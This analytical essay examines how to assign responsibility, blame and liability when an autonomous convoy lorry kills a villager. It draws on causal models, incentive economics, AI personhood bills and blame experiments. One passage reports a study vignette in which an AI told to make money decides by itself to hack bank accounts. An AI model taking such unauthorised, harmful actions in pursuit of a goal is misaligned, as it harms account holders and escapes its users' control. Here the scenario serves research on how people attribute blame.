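Roles tell an inquiry whom to question, but not how much difference each person's choice made. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure that. They ask how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person's act. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

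1/(k + 1)

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause at all. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. A single voter could have changed the result only if five others had switched sides first, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so each scores 1.

In the convoy, let L be 1 if the software recognised the man late, F be 1 if the lorry was driving fast, and D be 1 if he died. He died only because both things happened:

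D = min(L, F)

Correcting either failure would have saved him without any other change, so k is 0 for both. The designers and the operator therefore each score 1.

Now change the story. Suppose the software never recognised the man at all (N = 1), and a mechanic had also left the lorry with brakes too worn to stop it in time (W = 1). Either failure was enough to kill him:

D = max(N, W)

Suppose a man dies when both brakes and software fail, and either failure alone would have killed him. The usual test asks whether he would have lived but for a given failure, so it finds that neither one caused his death. Chockler and Halpern avoid this odd result. If the brakes had been sound, his life would have depended on the software. That requires one change to the facts, so the software's designers have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The same reasoning gives the mechanic 1/2 for the brakes.

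In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) uses the same two equations for a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and a dropped match, and stresses that any verdict depends on the chosen model. An engineer might object that the worn brakes had nothing to do with the death, because the lorry never tried to brake. A more detailed model can separate dying because the lorry did not brake from dying because its brakes failed. In that model, the mechanic scores 0 and the designers score 1. Halpern considers it an advantage that people then have to argue openly about which model fits the facts. This helps only if the facts are available. If the log had stopped at 01:00, an inquiry might not know whether the lorry had braked.

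The scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. In the original story, the designers' and operator's scores add up to 2. The commander also scores 1, because the man would have lived if the convoy had taken another road, and the dead man scores 1 because he would have lived if he had stayed at home. The measure identifies everyone whose acts made a difference, including people who did nothing wrong, so an inquiry still has to decide which of those acts were failures.

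The Shapley value, from game theory, does produce shares. It is the average amount each failure changes the outcome when the failures are added one at a time, in every possible order. The designers and the operator would get half each, which is convenient for dividing a compensation bill. But the designers and the mechanic would also get half each, so the method cannot distinguish failures that did harm only together from failures that would each have done it alone. Another drawback is that people who contribute more to a task may end up with more of the blame (*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024).

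Chockler and Halpern's measure is also useful before a convoy leaves. If a lorry has three independent detectors and any one of them can stop it, each scores 1/3 when all three work, and the lorry can still stop if two fail. A part that scores 1 has no backup, so engineers could look for such parts while there is still time to add another sensor.

### Judging the decision at release

Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened, which may be hard to establish for an unwatched convoy. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame depends on what the person believed beforehand. For each situation the person thought possible, multiply its probability by the responsibility the person would have in it, and add up the results:

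blame = Σ (probability of the situation × responsibility in that situation)

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. After they all fire, that marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. But if each thought they had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, all ten have the same blame, 1/10.

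Suppose the commander knew about the 60 setting, and thought there was a 10% chance that someone would cross in front of a lorry and a 1% chance that the software would recognise that person too late. In that case the commander would have responsibility 1, and otherwise there would be no death. The commander's blame is therefore

0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001

But the test report, which the commander had not read, put the chance of late recognition at 30% for people with animals, who are most of the people on that road at night. With that figure, the blame is

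0.10 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.03

or thirty times as much. Nothing that happened between 01:00 and 04:00 affects either number, so the loss of contact does not get in the way. Two commanders who sent out identical convoys with identical beliefs also get the same blame, even if only one convoy killed somebody. This is one answer to the problem of luck that troubled philosophers who trace harm back to the release.

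An inquiry has to decide whether to judge a commander by what they actually believed or by what a careful person would have believed. Using actual beliefs would reward people for not reading reports. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given their actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs they would have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient. A careful person's beliefs are the better standard for machines that cannot be watched in real time, because the people responsible for them can easily choose to stay ignorant.

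The calculation also leaves out intentions and alternatives, which matter for moral judgement but which Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately ignore. A commander who sent blood to a field hospital would get the same score as one who sent flags for a parade. The score is most useful for comparison, for example between the village road and a longer route where hardly anyone walks, and 0.03 does not mean that the commander is 3% guilty.

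### Paying for care that nobody can see

Neither score gives anyone a reason to be careful. Economists call this problem hidden action, which arises when one party pays for another's work but cannot see how much care goes into it. Suppose the army hires a company to run its convoys. Fitting thermal cameras would cost the company $250,000 and prevent one death on average over the lorries' working lives. If a death were traced to the company, a court would award the dead person's family $400,000, which is more than the cameras cost. But if investigators trace only one death in four to the company, it can expect to pay $100,000, so it saves money by leaving the cameras out.

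The standard remedy is to divide the damage by the chance of being caught:

$400,000 ÷ (1/4) = $1.6 million

With a penalty of four times the damage, the company expects to pay $400,000 per death and buys the cameras. In theory, this works for a large, wealthy company if someone knows the one-in-four figure, but nobody counts the deaths that go untraced.

Raising penalties to make up for untraced deaths works badly for soldiers. An operator cannot pay $1.6 million, and few people would think it fair to make a prison sentence four times as long because three other deaths went unsolved. Soldiers also control much of the evidence, so a heavier penalty gives them more reason to hide it. If they hide enough that only one death in ten is traced, the penalty has to rise to ten times the damage, which encourages even more hiding.

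A small firm with $500,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the fine. If it has a one in four chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most $125,000, which is half the price of the cameras. Compulsory insurance can help, but only if the insurer checks for cameras before it sets the premium.

States can pay, but with taxpayers' money, and the officials who approved the convoy may have left office by then. A state may also hold the only logs, which gives it some control over whether it is caught. Even under a system of war torts, the family would have to show whose lorry it was.

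Bengt Holmström, a Finnish economist, showed in 1979 that when care is hidden, rewards and penalties should depend on the outcome and on any other signal that reveals something more about care. Outcomes alone are a poor guide when accidents are rare. Suppose a careful operator's convoys kill someone once in 10,000 runs, and a careless operator's once in 2,000. After 200 runs, the chance that the careless operator still has a clean record is

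(1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 0.90

or 90%. An army that waits for a death would miss most careless operators and punish a few careful ones who were unlucky. It would learn more from checking the speed setting before each run, or from asking whether anyone had found out when the villagers move their animals. Jamming cannot destroy these signals, because they exist before the convoy leaves.

They can still mislead, because people who are paid for what others can measure tend to neglect the rest, as Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991. If promotion in the army depends on completed checklists, soldiers will complete them but may neglect work the checklists don't cover. Surprise inspections are harder to prepare for.

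Suppose five separate firms filled the five roles and split the $400,000 equally. Any one of them could prevent the death by spending $100,000, but none would, because each would save only $80,000 by doing so. In 1982 Holmström showed that no way of splitting a fixed total gives every member of a team the full incentive. For that, each member has to face the whole loss, so the penalties must add up to more than the damage. Chockler and Halpern's scores fit this rather well, since they give each necessary failure a score of 1, however many there are. The family need not receive five times its loss, because the rest could go to a public fund.

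Multiplying the penalty is easier to defend for concealing harm than for causing it. If people get away with hiding an accident three times out of four, someone who cares only about the penalty will report it when the penalty for reporting is less than a quarter of the penalty for being caught hiding it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics of such discounts for self-reporting in 1994. An operator who reports a near miss caused by a wrong setting might get a reprimand, while one who deletes the log loses their job. The discount cannot be so generous for a deliberate killing. For honest mistakes, it would give the army information about its convoys that it could hardly get otherwise.

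### What can a machine answer for?

Kun treats the AI itself as the actor that has to give an account, and in a limited sense a lorry could do that. It can record what it detected and report a collision when contact returns. Engineers can question it, in a way, by replaying its decisions with one input changed. They can then correct its software or withdraw it from service. An army benefits from requiring these capabilities in its lorries, because if a machine cannot report or be corrected, investigators have only the people's version of events.

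The comparison with a person fails when it comes to consequences. St Amant and colleagues argue that a robot does not care what happens to it. Reprogramming the lorry may change how it drives, but the lorry loses nothing by it. Sparrow made a similar point about punishment. This matters because Bovens's forum relies on the actor wanting to avoid a bad verdict, and the prospect of withdrawal will not make a lorry drive more carefully at 01:40.

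It can also be hard to decide which machine to hold accountable. St Amant and colleagues imagine an investigator who confronts a robot about a bad act. The robot might reply that it is only an exact copy of the culprit, or that its software has since been updated. A networked robot may also share its search engine and algorithms with many others, so it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. In the convoy, the other four lorries run the same software and would have killed the man too, so withdrawing only the third would be pointless. Withdrawing all five makes sense as a repair, but as a punishment it would include four lorries that hit nobody.

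Erskine adds that moral agency requires the ability to reflect on one's own reasons and choose differently, which current machines cannot do. Some designers hope to build weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to obey the ethics of war. Erskine thinks this borders on incoherence, because an agent that can really choose its principles can also choose to break them. Erskine's more immediate worry is that people who believe the machine shares their responsibility may feel less responsible themselves, although nobody else has taken on any of it. For these reasons, it is probably better to describe reporting and correction as duties of the people who design and keep the machine, and to call only those people accountable.

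### Legal persons made of software

A legal person does not have to be conscious. Companies can own property and pay damages, and maritime courts have long allowed a claimant to have a ship arrested and sold to meet a debt. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. If a self-driving lorry with its own insurance fund killed someone, the family could claim from that fund without finding out whether the designers or the operator had failed.

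But the family could claim just as easily from compulsory insurance, without the lorry being a legal person. Personhood would also make it possible to separate the lorry's debts from its owner's. If a company gave each lorry $10,000 and the law limited the company's liability to that amount, a family with a claim for $400,000 would lose $390,000. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic persons in 2018, and the Commission never proposed them.

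In the United States, lawmakers are mostly trying to rule out legal personhood for AI. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes a bill by Cody Maynard, a Republican, who said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Maynard wanted to stop companies from blaming the technology when, for example, a self-driving car crashes. Similar bills have passed or are under discussion in Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of Oklahoma's attempts to regulate AI stalled that session.

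Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* covers a broader bill, which would also prevent AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or running companies. It would rule out an insurance fund in the lorry's own name. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is introducing a bill in Kentucky to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

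These bills deal with a danger that is still mostly hypothetical, since no American court treats software as a person. Since 1 January 2026, California has instead barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). If the convoy had belonged to a Californian haulage company, its lawyers could not say that the lorry had acted on its own. They could still blame the software's designers, and the designers could blame the speed setting. Ohio's bill also leaves open how to divide accountability among people, since it makes "owners or developers" responsible without saying how much responsibility each bears.

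### Whom do people blame?

Juries, voters and the dead man's neighbours will divide blame without calculating 1/(k + 1). Psychologists have tested how people do this, mostly by asking volunteers to read a short story and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described accidents in which a car kills a pedestrian while one driver, human or machine, is steering and another can step in. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally, with blame scores of 53 and 50. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. A machine that was steering received a blame score of 57 if its backup was a human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore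 be too lenient with faulty software, and suggest national safety rules instead of lawsuits.

People may even take on the machine's share of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a person teamed with an AI than to a person teamed with another human. This happened even when they imagined themselves in the job. In one such study, they gave themselves an average of 56 points when teamed with an AI and 45 when teamed with a human. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to act differently. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance,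 but finding the effect in all four studies makes it fairly convincing, at least for banks.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that then decides to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, by 74 to 50. They blamed the user more, by 87 to 47, only when the user had ordered the hacking. When the roles were reversed, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, they rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25.

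The most likely explanation is that the stories differ in how clearly they show who made the harmful choice. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI clearly chose the crime by itself. In the bank studies the cause was unclear, and in the car crashes both the human and the automated driver had failed, so participants put more of the blame on the human. The convoy is more like the crashes because the software and the operator both contributed, though a missing log would make the cause less clear, as in the bank studies. In either case, the operator should expect more than an equal share of the blame. None of the stories mentioned that the machine had lost contact, a detail that might lead people to excuse the operator or to blame whoever sent the lorries out.

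The way an inquiry describes a machine may also matter. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgement blamed the machine less. Carro and Lagnado found that adding a careless developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In another version, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different.

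An army could benefit from this, perhaps unintentionally. Readers may judge the commander more gently if the army's report on the convoy describes a planner, a detector, a braking controller and three suppliers than if it describes a lorry that the commander sent through a village at night. If the army wrote down who answers for what before the convoy left, the commander's share of accountability would depend less on how someone later described the incident.
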